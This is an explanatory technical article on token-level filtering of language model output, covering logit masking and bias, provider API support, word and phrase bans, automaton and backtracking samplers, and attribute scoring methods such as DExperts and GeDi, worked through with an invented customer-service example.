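# Token-level filtering of language model output to enforce style and norms

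## How a model chooses its next word and where a filter acts

Token-level filtering controls what a language model writes by changing how each token, a word or piece of a word, is chosen. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, and it writes by repeating that prediction. After each prediction, other software can forbid some candidate tokens and make others more or less likely before one is chosen. Companies use this to keep slurs out of a chatbot's replies or to force output into a format that another program can read. Some would also like to use it to enforce norms, meaning standards for what should or should not be said, but a norm is usually harder to define than a list of words.

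### From scores to words

The unit a model produces at each step is a token, often a whole word and sometimes a fragment of one. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in that vocabulary. This score is the logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For a token x with logit z(x),

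p(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y)),

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the total come to one. Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to all of them changes nothing, while a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

In an invented example, a shop uses a language model to write customer-service replies, and its norm is that a reply must not blame the customer. The model has produced "The payment failed because you". Suppose the next token can only be "entered", "forgot", "failed" or "may", with logits of 2.08, 1.79, 1.39 and 0.69 respectively. Their exponentials are about 8, 6, 4 and 2, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

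Decoding means choosing tokens one at a time from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "entered". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "may" would come up about one time in ten. Either way, the decoder appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. A hundred-token reply takes a hundred such rounds, and a filter can act in each one.

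Two common settings change the probabilities before a token is drawn. Temperature (T) divides every logit before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the four probabilities in the example become roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16. Top-p truncation is a kind of filter that uses only probability. It keeps the smallest group of most-probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p set to 0.85, "entered", "forgot" and "failed" together reach 0.90, so top-p discards "may", the only candidate that does not lead straight into an accusation.

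### Masking and reweighting

A filter meant to enforce a rule has two basic operations available. Masking sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y), with the sum over y in A,

for any x in A, and zero for everything else. Suppose the shop bans "forgot" and "failed". The two remaining tokens had 0.50 between them, so "entered" rises to 0.80 and "may" to 0.20.

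The ban does not help the shop much. It removes two accusing words but doubles the probability of "entered", and the most likely continuation might well be "entered the wrong number", which blames the customer as plainly as "forgot" would have. Masking does not change the ratios among the remaining tokens, so "entered" is still four times as likely as "may".

Banning "entered" as well would also block "you entered everything correctly, but our bank's server was down", which is the sort of reply the shop wants. Whether "entered" is acceptable depends on words the model has not yet produced. A filter therefore needs to estimate the value of a prefix, which is the probability that a text beginning this way will satisfy the constraint once it is finished.

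Reweighting is the gentler operation. It adds a number, the bias b(x), to a token's logit before the softmax:

z′(x) = z(x) + b(x).

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each p(x) by exp(b(x)) and then rescales. A bias of −1 cuts a token's weight relative to the untouched tokens to about 37 percent of what it was, and a bias of +2 multiplies that weight by about 7.4. Nothing becomes impossible. For the four candidates, rounded to two places, the operations give:

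| Next token | Unfiltered | "forgot" and "failed" masked | Bias of −1 on "forgot" and "failed" | Bias of +2 on "may" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entered | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| forgot | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| failed | 0.20 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| may | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The last column does more for the shop than the ban does, although it forbids nothing.

Masking is reweighting with a bias of minus infinity, and programmers usually implement it that way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Sampling & Decoding Algorithms*, a tutorial for engineers, describes masking and logit bias as uses of the same hook, a point in the program where code can edit the logits before sampling. Commercial interfaces approximate a ban with a large finite number. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the bias can range from −100 to 100, and the two extremes should result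 in a ban and exclusive selection. A bias of −100 multiplies a token's odds by exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which in practice bans that token, but the word can still appear if the model spells it with other tokens.

The effect of a moderate bias depends on the token's original probability. Adding 5 to the logit of a token with probability 0.10 raises its probability to about 0.94. The same bias raises a probability of 0.0001 to only about 0.015, so the token remains rare. The bias also applies at every position, including those where it wasn't intended. OpenAI's help page for developers gives an example that adds 5 to "microwave" after the words "To reheat the soup, use a", and advises a smaller value if the model starts repeating the word.

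The order of operations also matters. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists penalties on the logits first, then temperature, then truncation, then the draw. With the shop's ban and top-p at 0.85, applying the mask first gives "entered" a probability of 0.80, which is below the threshold, so "may" survives too. Truncating first removes "may", and the mask then leaves "entered" as the only option. Order matters for temperature and reweighting as well. At T = 0.5, a bias of −1 added before the division has the same effect as a bias of −2 added after it.

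Under greedy decoding, the shop's ban would change nothing at this position, because "entered" is the top candidate with or without it. A bias on "may" would have to exceed the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, for "may" to overtake "entered". vLLM's *Logits Processors*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source program for running language models, separates edits that can change which token has the highest logit from edits that cannot, because greedy decoding can in principle skip the second kind to save computation.

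All of these edits make the text differ from what the same model would have produced without a filter. Researchers often estimate the resulting loss of fluency with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a language model assigns to a text. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. A token with probability 0.10 counts the same as a choice among ten equally likely options.

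### Other places to intervene

Filtering is one of several ways to get a model to follow a norm, and they differ mainly in where they act. Prompting puts the rule into the text the model reads. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, includes a sample prompt telling the model to avoid "delve", "leverage", "it's worth noting" and other stock phrases. Such an instruction shifts the logits, often by a lot, but every one of those phrases remains possible. Further training changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers from which it computes its logits, and so affects everything that version of the model writes. Internal steering leaves the parameters alone and alters the intermediate values used to compute the logits. The last option is to check the finished text. A person or program reads the complete reply and rejects or rewrites it, perhaps with the help of a toxicity classifier,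 a program trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to strike readers as insulting, hateful or otherwise abusive. This kind of check can use the whole sentence "you entered the wrong number", which isn't yet available to a filter acting just after "you". However, the customer has to wait while the system generates a full reply that it may then discard. Only a mask guarantees that a given token will not appear at a given position, though that guarantee is very narrow. The shop can use several of these methods at once.

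### Who can reach the logits

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can filter it this way. This is possible with every open-weight model, because the developer has published its parameters for download. Software for running such models generally supports these filters already. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, which documents the company's Dynamo software, describes an interface for code that receives the tokens so far and the next-token logits, and can modify those logits at every decoding step. The shop's ban would need only a few lines of such code.

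Customers of a hosted model, by contrast, send a request over an application programming interface (API) and get text back, while the logits stay on the provider's servers. They can filter tokens only if the provider offers a control for it, and fewer of the largest providers now do.

OpenAI has the most direct one. Its Chat Completions interface accepts a parameter called logit_bias, which maps tokens to bias values. It can also return the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, which is enough to make a table like the one above. OpenAI warns that support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer. Most of the strongest current models are reasoning models.

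Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lists logit_bias, temperature, top-p and log-probabilities as unsupported with reasoning models, in documentation covering models from o1 to GPT-5.5. In its guide to the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the log-probability settings whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning cannot be turned off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so those settings are never available on them. The guide does not mention logit_bias. Developers would do best to assume that logit bias works only when a model answers without reasoning, and to test the specific model before relying on it.

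Anthropic offers even less. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets code written for OpenAI's interface run against Anthropic's Claude models. The layer ignores logit_bias and the log-probability settings, and it gives no error for most unsupported settings. A developer who moved a word ban from OpenAI to Claude this way would get neither the ban nor an error message, which seems to me worse than rejecting the request.

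Anthropic's interface has no equivalent. The request parameters in Anthropic's Ruby library include no logit bias, and the library marks top-p and top-k (truncation to a fixed number of candidates) as deprecated for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, any non-default value for temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The October entry for Claude Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describes similar errors.

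Google has also limited developers' control over decoding. The configuration options it lists for Gemini models on Firebase, its platform for app developers, include penalties for repeated tokens but no logit bias. Temperature, top-k and top-p have no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google advises developers who want more deterministic responses to write explicit rules into the system instructions, the standing text that precedes a conversation, which in effect replaces a decoding control with a prompt.

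Reasoning models pose a problem even for someone with full access to the logits, because their reasoning is also made of tokens. In one sample response that Microsoft published, 1,792 of the 2,919 generated tokens are hidden reasoning. A mask applied to every generated token would stop the shop's model from using "forgot" while it works out what went wrong with the payment, even though the customer may have forgotten something. Whoever writes the filter has to decide whether to apply it only to the visible reply.

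Hosted models still offer some constraints on form. Developers using OpenAI's interface can require output that matches a JSON schema, a formal description of which fields a piece of structured data must contain. They can also supply a grammar or a regular expression (a compact pattern for matching text) to limit what the model writes as input to a custom tool. Such systems commonly mask, at each step, every token that would break the format. As a workaround, the shop could have the model write its reply as input to a tool and supply a grammar that allows only approved opening phrases. But it would have to choose those phrases in advance, and it could not raise the probability of "may" from 0.10 to 0.45.

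## Banning words and phrases

The simplest filter is a static list of forbidden tokens. A program compiles the list before generation starts and masks those tokens at every step, whatever the text so far. This is enough for a few rules. The clearest example is a lipogram, a text that avoids one letter of the alphabet. A text contains no "e" exactly when none of its tokens does, so if the program masks every token with an "e" in it, the model cannot break the rule.

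*Most Language Models can be Poets too* (Roush, Basu and colleagues, 2023) tested a ban on the letter "e" with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The figures are dated, but the demonstration is still the easiest to follow. The test material came from books written without the letter, including Ernest Vincent Wright's *Gadsby* and Georges Perec's *A Void*. Unfiltered GPT-2 broke the rule 28.2 percent of the time. Further training on the books cut that to 0.5 percent after five passes and 0.3 percent after twenty. With the mask, the rate was zero for all three versions of the model. A mask can hardly fail at this task, so the more informative result is that the model still used an "e" occasionally after twenty passes through the books.

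The mask also lowered perplexity on held-out passages, from 237.4 to 211.5 for the original model and from 75.6 to 75.1 for the most heavily trained one. Roush and colleagues count this as an improvement, but perplexity could not have risen, because every token in an e-less book is allowed and masking the other tokens can only raise the probability of the allowed ones. The drop therefore doesn't measure how well the filtered model writes. Roush and colleagues also observed that heavily filtered models drifted into gibberish, repetition, profanity and computer code, and that the risk grew with the number and probability of the tokens removed.

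### Why words are harder than letters

A filter cannot reliably detect a word by checking for a single token. Several different tokens may each represent the whole word, or none may, and the pieces that spell it also appear in other words.

Latitude, the company behind the text-adventure game *AI Dungeon*, ran into the difficulty of banning words within months of getting access to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Its players could ban words from their stories, and some banned "suddenly" because it often meant their character was about to die. According to Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, the vocabulary had three tokens for that word: one with a leading space, one with a capital letter, and one with both. The lower-case form without a space had no token of its own, so the model had to build it from smaller tokens.

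Latitude also asked the model for the capital of France with a bias of −10 on the token " Paris". The model answered " paris" in lower case, built from the tokens " par" and "is". When Latitude penalised " par" as well, the model answered "France is a country". Latitude still chose to handle words of several tokens by lowering the probability of the first token, and accepted that this would block some harmless words. For example, if a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token of "catatonic" also blocks the word "cat".

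Banning a punctuation mark can require an even longer list of tokens. sam-paech's *squash the em-dash* lists 54 tokens to ban to stop one OpenAI model from producing em dashes and similar long dashes. The model's vocabulary contains tokens that combine a dash with the word after it, such as "and" or "which", and others that combine it with a full stop or a line break.

Even when every English token for a word is banned, a model can still write the word in another language. In a 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer posting as xiao.lu reported banning "online" in the small model GPT-4o mini and getting a summary that used the Russian word, in the phrase "онлайн chat". Banning all four tokens for the word, with and without a capital or a leading space, did not help, and other runs produced Korean. Another developer in the thread banned the two obvious tokens for "Hello World"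 and asked the larger GPT-4o to say the phrase. The model wrote "hello, world!". When the developer also banned those four tokens, including the comma and the exclamation mark, the model wrote "Hello World" with stray spaces around it, using tokens that were not on the list.

These are anecdotes about 2024 models, and the posters saw only the small one switch languages. But the same problem can arise in other models, because when a model is about to write "online", several of the next most likely tokens may be other ways of writing it.

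Current software bans multi-token words more precisely than Latitude did. The bad_words option in vLLM's *sampling params* blocks only the last token of a banned sequence, and only when that token would complete the sequence. For example, a ban on "catatonic" allows "cat" but blocks "atonic" directly after it. The code in vLLM's *logits process* also encodes each banned word both with and without a leading space. It does not vary the capitalization, so an operator who wants to ban both "Forgot" and "forgot" has to list both.

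This still leaves other ways to split the same word into tokens, and it takes effect only after the model has begun the word. If the model has written " par" and cannot write "is", it has to complete " par" some other way, perhaps as "part" or "parish", even if the result doesn't fit the sentence.

### Banning every token that matches a stem

One fix is to use a much broader static list. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used such a list to make models play Taboo in Italian. In Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card or anything derived from them.

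Candussio and colleagues' program first reduces each forbidden word to its stem, the part that its inflected forms share, and its lemma, its dictionary form. It then bans every token in the vocabulary that begins with a forbidden stem or lemma, which catches the inflected forms. It also bans every token that is itself the beginning of a forbidden stem or lemma, which stops the model from spelling the word in pieces. The program builds this mask once per card, before generation, and applies it at every step of the description. The researchers left the model's reasoning unmasked.

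If the rule is applied literally to the shop's ban on "forgot" and its lemma "forget", it correctly removes "forgotten", "forgets" and "forgetful". But it also removes "f", "fo" and "for", because "forgot" begins with all three, so the shop's messages to customers would not contain the word "for".

One card had a similar problem. Its target was *accipicchia*, an Italian exclamation of surprise, and it forbade the phrase *per la miseria*. The software treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as separate forbidden words and masked 2,171 tokens, among them common prepositions, the Italian word for "width" and the English word "permitting". Across 194 cards, it masked an average of 469 tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the 262,145-token vocabulary. That share somewhat understates the effect, because short function words are more likely than long rare words to be the beginning of something on the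 list, and they occur far more often in text.

### Compiling a pattern into an automaton

A static mask ignores the preceding text, so it bans "atonic" everywhere or nowhere, when the ban should apply only after "cat". A finite automaton can keep track of the preceding text. It is a set of states joined by arrows, each arrow labelled with a character. A program reads a text by following the matching arrow for each character, and it accepts the text if there is always an arrow to follow and the last one leads to a state marked as final. Software can convert any regular expression, in the strict mathematical sense, into a finite automaton.

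The difficulty is that automata read characters while language models write tokens. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, connect the two with a transducer, an automaton that also produces output. Theirs takes in tokens and puts out the characters that spell them. Feeding its output into the character automaton, and merging the two into a single machine, gives an automaton whose arrows carry tokens. At each decoding step the program then

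1. looks up the arrows that leave the current state,
2. masks every token that has no arrow there,
3. lets the model choose among the rest, and
4. follows the arrow for the chosen token to the next state.

Koo and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of five tokens, "f", "oo", "foo", "for" and "food", and a pattern that requires one or more repetitions of "foo" followed by "d". Working through the pattern gives these masks:

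| Text so far | Legal next tokens | Masked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | f, foo, food | oo, for |
| f | oo | f, foo, for, food |
| foo | f, foo, food | oo, for |
| food | none, the text ends | all five |

The third row applies whether the model wrote "foo" as one token or as "f" and "oo", because both tokenizations lead to the same state. This prevents the failure that let " paris" get past the ban.

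Banning a word requires an automaton that accepts every text in which the word does not occur. To ban "cat" as a whole word, the automaton has a state for when the current word so far reads "cat". This state has arrows for letters but none for spaces or punctuation marks, and the text cannot end there. The model can still continue with "atonic" to write "catatonic". The program masks the token "cat." because the automaton has no arrow for the full stop after "cat".

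Bans are awkward to enforce with an automaton because they permit almost every token at almost every step. Koo and colleagues point out that a state which accepts nearly any character has nearly as many arrows as there are tokens, and common vocabularies exceed 100,000 tokens. They avoid this by computing masks in advance for broad classes, such as "any token without a line break", and using one arrow for a whole class.

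Careless handling of tokens can also make answers less accurate. In *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) had the open-weight model Mistral 7B solve school mathematics problems and answer in JSON. The model often writes neighbouring characters, such as a space and a quotation mark, as a single token. A naive filter that accepts only one grammatical unit at a time masks that token, so the model has to write the same JSON with a less familiar sequence of tokens. Accuracy fell from 41.5 percent without a filter to 30.8 percent with the naive one. It was 41.8 percent with a filter that allowed every valid output the unfiltered model could produce. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that filters built on regular expressions typically avoid the problem. A word ban should likewise allow any permitted text, however the model divides it into tokens.

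An automaton still cannot remove text the model has already written. If "cat" is banned and the model has written "She stroked the cat", the automaton masks the space and the full stop, so the model has to continue with a word such as "cats" or "catalogue". A stricter pattern may leave no good continuation.

### Letting the phrase appear, then going back

Backtracking removes forbidden expressions after the model writes them. A program checks the text as the model generates it, and when a forbidden expression appears, the program deletes it and has the model choose again from the place where the expression began. Candussio and colleagues built a version of this for their Taboo cards. It waits until a word is complete and compares the word's stem with the forbidden ones. If they match, it returns to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position only, and lets the model continue.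 On the *accipicchia* card, this leaves almost the whole language available until the model writes a forbidden word.

Backtracking to the start of a banned phrase works better than blocking its last token. Suppose a shop bans the phrase "you forgot". A filter that blocks only "forgot" leaves "The payment failed because you" in place, and the next token is "entered" with probability 0.57, "failed" with 0.29 or "may" with 0.14. The reply is still about what the customer did. Backtracking makes the model choose again at "you". If the candidates after "because" were "you" at 0.70, "our" at 0.20 and "the" at 0.10, removing "you" raises the probability of "our" to two thirds, and the sentence can go on to describe a problem with the bank's server.

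*Antislop*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, presents the most thoroughly tested sampler of this kind. The sampler is designed to remove "slop", words and phrases that models use so often that readers recognise the text as machine-made. The method compares word frequencies in a model's fiction with those in human writing and bans what the model overuses most. Some patterns appeared more than 1,000 times as often in model output as in human text. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models examined.

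The sampler works as follows.

1. The model generates text, and the sampler stores the leading candidates and their probabilities at each position.
2. The sampler searches the text for banned strings, ignoring capitals. It matches whole words only, so a ban on "cat" does not touch "cation".
3. When it finds one, it locates the first token of the banned string and discards that token and everything after it.
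4. It lowers the probability of that token, at that position only, according to p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban.
5. It rescales the stored probabilities, applies the usual truncation and draws again. No new call to the model is necessary for this draw.
6. If the draw brings back the same token, the sampler lets the expression stand and marks the position so that it will not go back there again. Otherwise the model continues from the new token.

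Because the search in step 2 runs on text, it finds the phrase whichever tokens the model used to write it. If the model writes the phrase again with different tokens, that triggers a second return. The penalty still falls on a single token, so if the phrase was "voice barely above a whisper", "voice" becomes unlikely at that position even for a harmless continuation such as "voice cracked". The penalty applies only at that position in that text, whereas Latitude's method would have made "voice" less likely everywhere.

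### Soft bans

At s = 1 the formula divides the probability by ten billion, which is effectively a complete ban. Smaller values give a soft ban, which lets the word through when there is no reasonable alternative. Whether the word gets through depends on the truncation in step 5. The paper's example uses min-p truncation, which discards every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most probable token's.

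In the example, the ban covers "tapestry", a word language models use often, but the user has asked for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model writes "The art of Tapestry", which triggers the ban. "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99 at that position, and the next most likely token, "Mural", had 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the formula divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times that of "Mural". Min-p sampling at 0.1 then removes every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. This leaves "Tapestry" as the only candidate, so the model can still use the word in the essay.

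In the shop's reply, the same setting acts as a full ban. It lowers the probability of "forgot" from 0.30 to 0.003, while "entered" stands at 0.40, so min-p removes "forgot" altogether. The effect depends only on the banned word's probability relative to the alternatives, not on what the user asked for.

The right strength is therefore hard to guess in advance. *Antislop* reports the best balance at s = 0.4, which suppressed banned patterns in 90 percent of ordinary writing and fully permitted them when the prompt demanded a short story that used the phrase three times. But in the tapestry example, s = 0.4 would cut the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.000099, about a fifth of that of "Mural". Both words would survive min-p at 0.1, and the essay on tapestry weaving would open with "Mural" five times out of six. In the paper's test, the alternatives presumably had probabilities much lower than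 0.0005 because the prompt demanded an exact phrase. The same strength is more likely to suppress a banned word when the user only mentions its subject than when the user demands the word itself.

### Results and costs

The main comparison used gemma-3-12b, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, and ban lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. The shortest list consisted of 1,000 single words, 500 two-word combinations and 500 three-word combinations. At full strength, the sampler removed every banned pattern at all three sizes and maintained the writing quality of the unfiltered model, which scored about 68 out of 100. Plain token bans scored 28 with the 8,000-pattern list, and the paper calls them unusable even with 2,000 patterns. The cause is probably the same problem Latitude ran into, on a scale several thousand times larger. The tokens that begin the 8,000 banned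 words and phrases also begin a large share of other words and phrases, and a token ban blocks those tokens at every position.

Another language model, instructed to be critical, assigned these scores by grading spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition and overall quality, each from 0 to 20. No human readers repeated the grading, which the paper lists as future work. The fall from 68 to 28 is too large to be explained by the judge's taste. The claim that the sampler does not reduce quality depends much more on the judge, since a model may miss small awkwardnesses that a person would notice. It may also give no credit for removing stock constructions, which was the sampler's purpose. The paper notes that standard quality measures rarely penalise them.

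Banning phrases during sampling slows generation. A list of 1,000 banned patterns cut throughput (the number of tokens generated per second on the same hardware) by 69 percent, and a list of 8,000 cut it by 96 percent, which means the same text took 25 times as long. *Antislop* treats these as worst cases. The lists contained the patterns the model was most likely to write, so the sampler often had to backtrack. The version tested also checked the text only after each chunk, so it had to discard everything from the banned phrase to the end of the chunk. A list of twenty phrases would slow generation far less. For busy services, the paper recommends training the model to avoid the banned patterns instead.

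When a sampler can backtrack, a chat service that normally shows each word as it arrives has to hold back any words the sampler may still withdraw. Backtracking also requires access to the candidate tokens' probabilities and a way to resume from the middle of a text, which in practice favors open-weight models.

A backtracking sampler can forbid patterns that no list of tokens could describe. The construction "it's not X, it's Y" may span a hundred characters, and the sampler can't tell from "it's not" whether the second half will follow. It therefore searches the text generated so far with regular expressions and, on a match, goes back to where the pattern began. This ban reduced the construction's rate to zero in qwen3-4b, a small open-weight model that overuses it.

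### Spellings and word forms that slip past

Searching the text solves the problem of tokens, but someone still has to list the strings to search for. The list of words that models overuse has separate entries for "flickered", "flicker" and "flickering" because a string search treats them as three different strings.

In languages with richer grammar, there is a wide gap between blocking a word's exact form and blocking all its forms. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) translated English into Czech, banned the words that appeared in the first translation but not in the reference translation, and translated again. Their model was trained to read a list of forbidden words along with the sentence. Only 9 percent of the banned words came back in exactly the same form, but the figure rose to 34 percent when any form of the word was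 counted. In one sentence with eight banned words, four returned with a different ending, and a fifth, *diskusi* ("discussion"), returned in its alternative spelling *diskuzi*. In another, an opening quotation mark changed how the tokenizer split the next word, and the banned word reappeared letter for letter.

Filtering at the decoding stage also let banned words through. When Jon and colleagues banned every content word of the first translation and discarded any candidate that contained one, 9 percent of the words still appeared. The translations' BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 46.5 to 8.7. This is an extreme test because it forbids most of the good words at once, but it shows how much quality can suffer when a ban covers what the sentence is about.

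Jon and colleagues also trained a version of the model on stems, so that one entry would cover all the forms of a word. This version kept banned words out less well than the plain list did, and translation quality dropped. The share of banned words that survived in their exact form rose from 9 to 22 percent, and the share that survived in any form rose from 34 to 39 percent. Jon and colleagues report partial success because the gap between the two shares narrowed from 25 percentage points to 17, but it narrowed only because exact survivals rose more.

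The shop's task is easier in English, where "forget" has only a few forms and one regular expression can cover them all. But the model can still write "you neglected to enter the security code" or "the code must have slipped your mind".

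## Scoring tokens for tone and toxicity

A shop that bans "you neglected to" and "slipped your mind" still has countless other ways of blaming a customer to list. The alternative is to give each candidate token an attribute score, a number for how well it fits a property such as politeness or non-toxicity, and to shift its probability by that score. Most methods of this kind have the form

z′(x) = z(x) + strength × score(x).

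Token scoring is ordinary reweighting, except that a program calculates each token's bias and the operator sets only the strength. The hard part is getting a score that measures what the operator intends.

### Counting words in labelled texts

The cheapest scores come from counting. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, present SWAI, a method that needs only a collection of texts with labels such as "polite", "neutral" and "impolite". For each token v, SWAI compares the odds of finding v in one class r with the odds of finding it in all the other classes:

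s(v, r) = (log-odds of v in r − log-odds of v in the rest) / standard error.

The division keeps rare words from getting high scores by luck. Suppose a shop has 10,000 tokens of polite replies and 10,000 tokens of impolite ones, and "may" occurs 60 times in the first set and 20 times in the second. The log-odds differ by about 1.10. The standard error is roughly the square root of 1/60 + 1/20, or 0.26, so "may" scores about 4.3 for politeness. A word that occurs three times in the polite replies and once in the impolite ones has the same ratio, but its score is only about 0.95. (SWAI also smooths the counts, which this example leaves out.)

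SWAI builds the table of scores once. At each decoding step, it takes the model's 100 most likely tokens, ranks them by score and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top half. This multiplies the weight of each favoured token by about 4.5 relative to the rest. The process takes almost no time because it only involves looking up numbers and adding them.

An and colleagues tested SWAI on news articles that exist in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions for learners of English. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, paraphrased the articles at a target level, and GPT-4o's judgement of the result matched that level 84.5 percent of the time. Human annotators recognised the intended level less often, in 78 percent of judgements for elementary texts, 63 percent for intermediate and 73 percent for advanced. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy fell by 28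 to 46 percentage points, so the effect comes from the word statistics rather than from simply disturbing the logits.

A judge of reading level may measure nothing else about a text. An elementary-level sample from An and colleagues, about saving the Amazon, uses simple words but fails to support its own claim. It says that rainforest does not exist only in Africa and then adds, "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa."

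In the toxicity table, "you" has the highest score, ahead of every swear word. "Her", "I", "black" and "woman" are also among the top 50, while "the", "government", "percent" and various digits lead the non-toxic list. The counts seem to largely reflect the difference between conversation and news reports. A filter that favours the non-toxic list will tend to avoid some subjects as well as insults.

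In the politeness table, "you" ranks fifth among the polite tokens, presumably because of phrases like "could you". The shop would make "you" less likely by steering away from toxicity and more likely by steering toward politeness. Each token has one score for all contexts, so either change would be the same in "thank you" as in "the payment failed because you".

### Contrasting two predictions

A score can take account of context if it comes from a model that has read the text so far. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained two small language models for this purpose. One, the expert, learned from text with the wanted property, and the other, the anti-expert, from text with the unwanted one. At every step both models read the same text as the main model and compute their own logits, z⁺ and z⁻. The filter then uses

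z′(x) = z(x) + α (z⁺(x) − z⁻(x)),

where α is the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies p(x) by the ratio p⁺(x)/p⁻(x) raised to the power α, and rescales.

Take the shop's sentence one word earlier, at "The payment failed because", with "you", "our" and "the" as the only candidates. The shop has trained an expert on replies that customers liked and an anti-expert on replies that drew complaints. With invented figures, the step looks like this:

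| Next token | Unfiltered | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| you | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| our | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

For α = 1, the weights are 0.70 × 0.375, 0.20 × 4 and 0.10 × 3, or about 0.26, 0.80 and 0.30. Dividing each by their sum, 1.36, gives the probabilities in the table. For α = 2, the filter squares the ratios first, and the probability of "you" falls close to zero. After "Thank", however, both small models would give "you" a similar probability, so the ratio would be close to 1 and the filter would leave its weight almost unchanged.

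*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) runs one small model twice, once with a label for the wanted property and once with a label for its opposite. From the two results it computes, by Bayes' rule, the probability P(c | x) that the text belongs to the wanted class c if token x comes next. It then multiplies the main model's probability p(x) by P(c | x) to the power ω. Comparing the two results cancels whatever the training texts for the two labels have in common. For example, a model that learned positive and negative tone from film reviews tends to write words like "cinematic" about any subject. These words are about equally likely under both labels, so the comparison mostly reflects tone.

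These methods replaced a much slower one, PPLM. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues attached a small classifier or a word list to the model to score its output. At each step, they used gradients, which indicate how the score would respond to small changes in the model's internal activations, to push those activations in the desired direction. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM, 0.095 for GeDi and 0.060 for the same model with no filter.

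In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 52 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts. DExperts lowered that share to 13 percent and GeDi to 22 percent. PPLM, which they ran on only a tenth of the prompts because it requires so much computation, left it unchanged. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32 with DExperts and to 60 with GeDi. The absolute numbers are dated. A more lasting finding is that about 650 toxic comments were enough to train an anti-expert that roughly matched GeDi.

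DExperts remains a common baseline, and An and colleagues compared SWAI with it on toxicity. They asked each method to write both toxic and non-toxic text. With a written instruction alone, the model wrote toxic text in only 0.5 percent of the cases that called for it and never in the others, so a filter could not improve the non-toxic cases. SWAI wrote toxic text in 38 percent of the cases that called for it. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher than that of DExperts (78.3 against 76.9 percent), but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was lower (0.552 against 0.585).

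Even this comparison is uncertain, because the numbers may well rest on different mixes of texts or different ways of averaging. The precision and recall that An and colleagues give for DExperts would produce an F1 of about 0.65. Their figures for SWAI imply that about a third of its texts had a toxic target, whereas those for the written instruction imply half. The numbers also measure how well each method produces toxicity on demand more than how well it prevents it.

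Training two extra models is a nuisance, and both must divide text into the same tokens as the main model. Self-debiasing, which Schick and colleagues proposed in 2021, gets its contrast from the main model alone. The operator describes the unwanted behaviour in words, and the program puts the description in front of the text as if to request it: "The following text blames the customer:". The model then predicts the next token twice, with and without this prefix. If Δ(x) is the probability of x without the prefix minus its probability with it, the filter leaves the weight of x unchanged when Δ(x) is zero or positive. When Δ(x) is negative, the filter uses

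p′(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(λΔ(x)),

with λ as the strength. Suppose the prefix raises "you" from 0.70 to 0.90 and lowers the other two candidates to 0.05 each. Then Δ is −0.20 for "you", and at λ = 10 its weight falls to about 14 percent of what it was. After rescaling, "you" has a probability of 0.24, "our" 0.51 and "the" 0.25. At λ = 50, "you" is practically gone.

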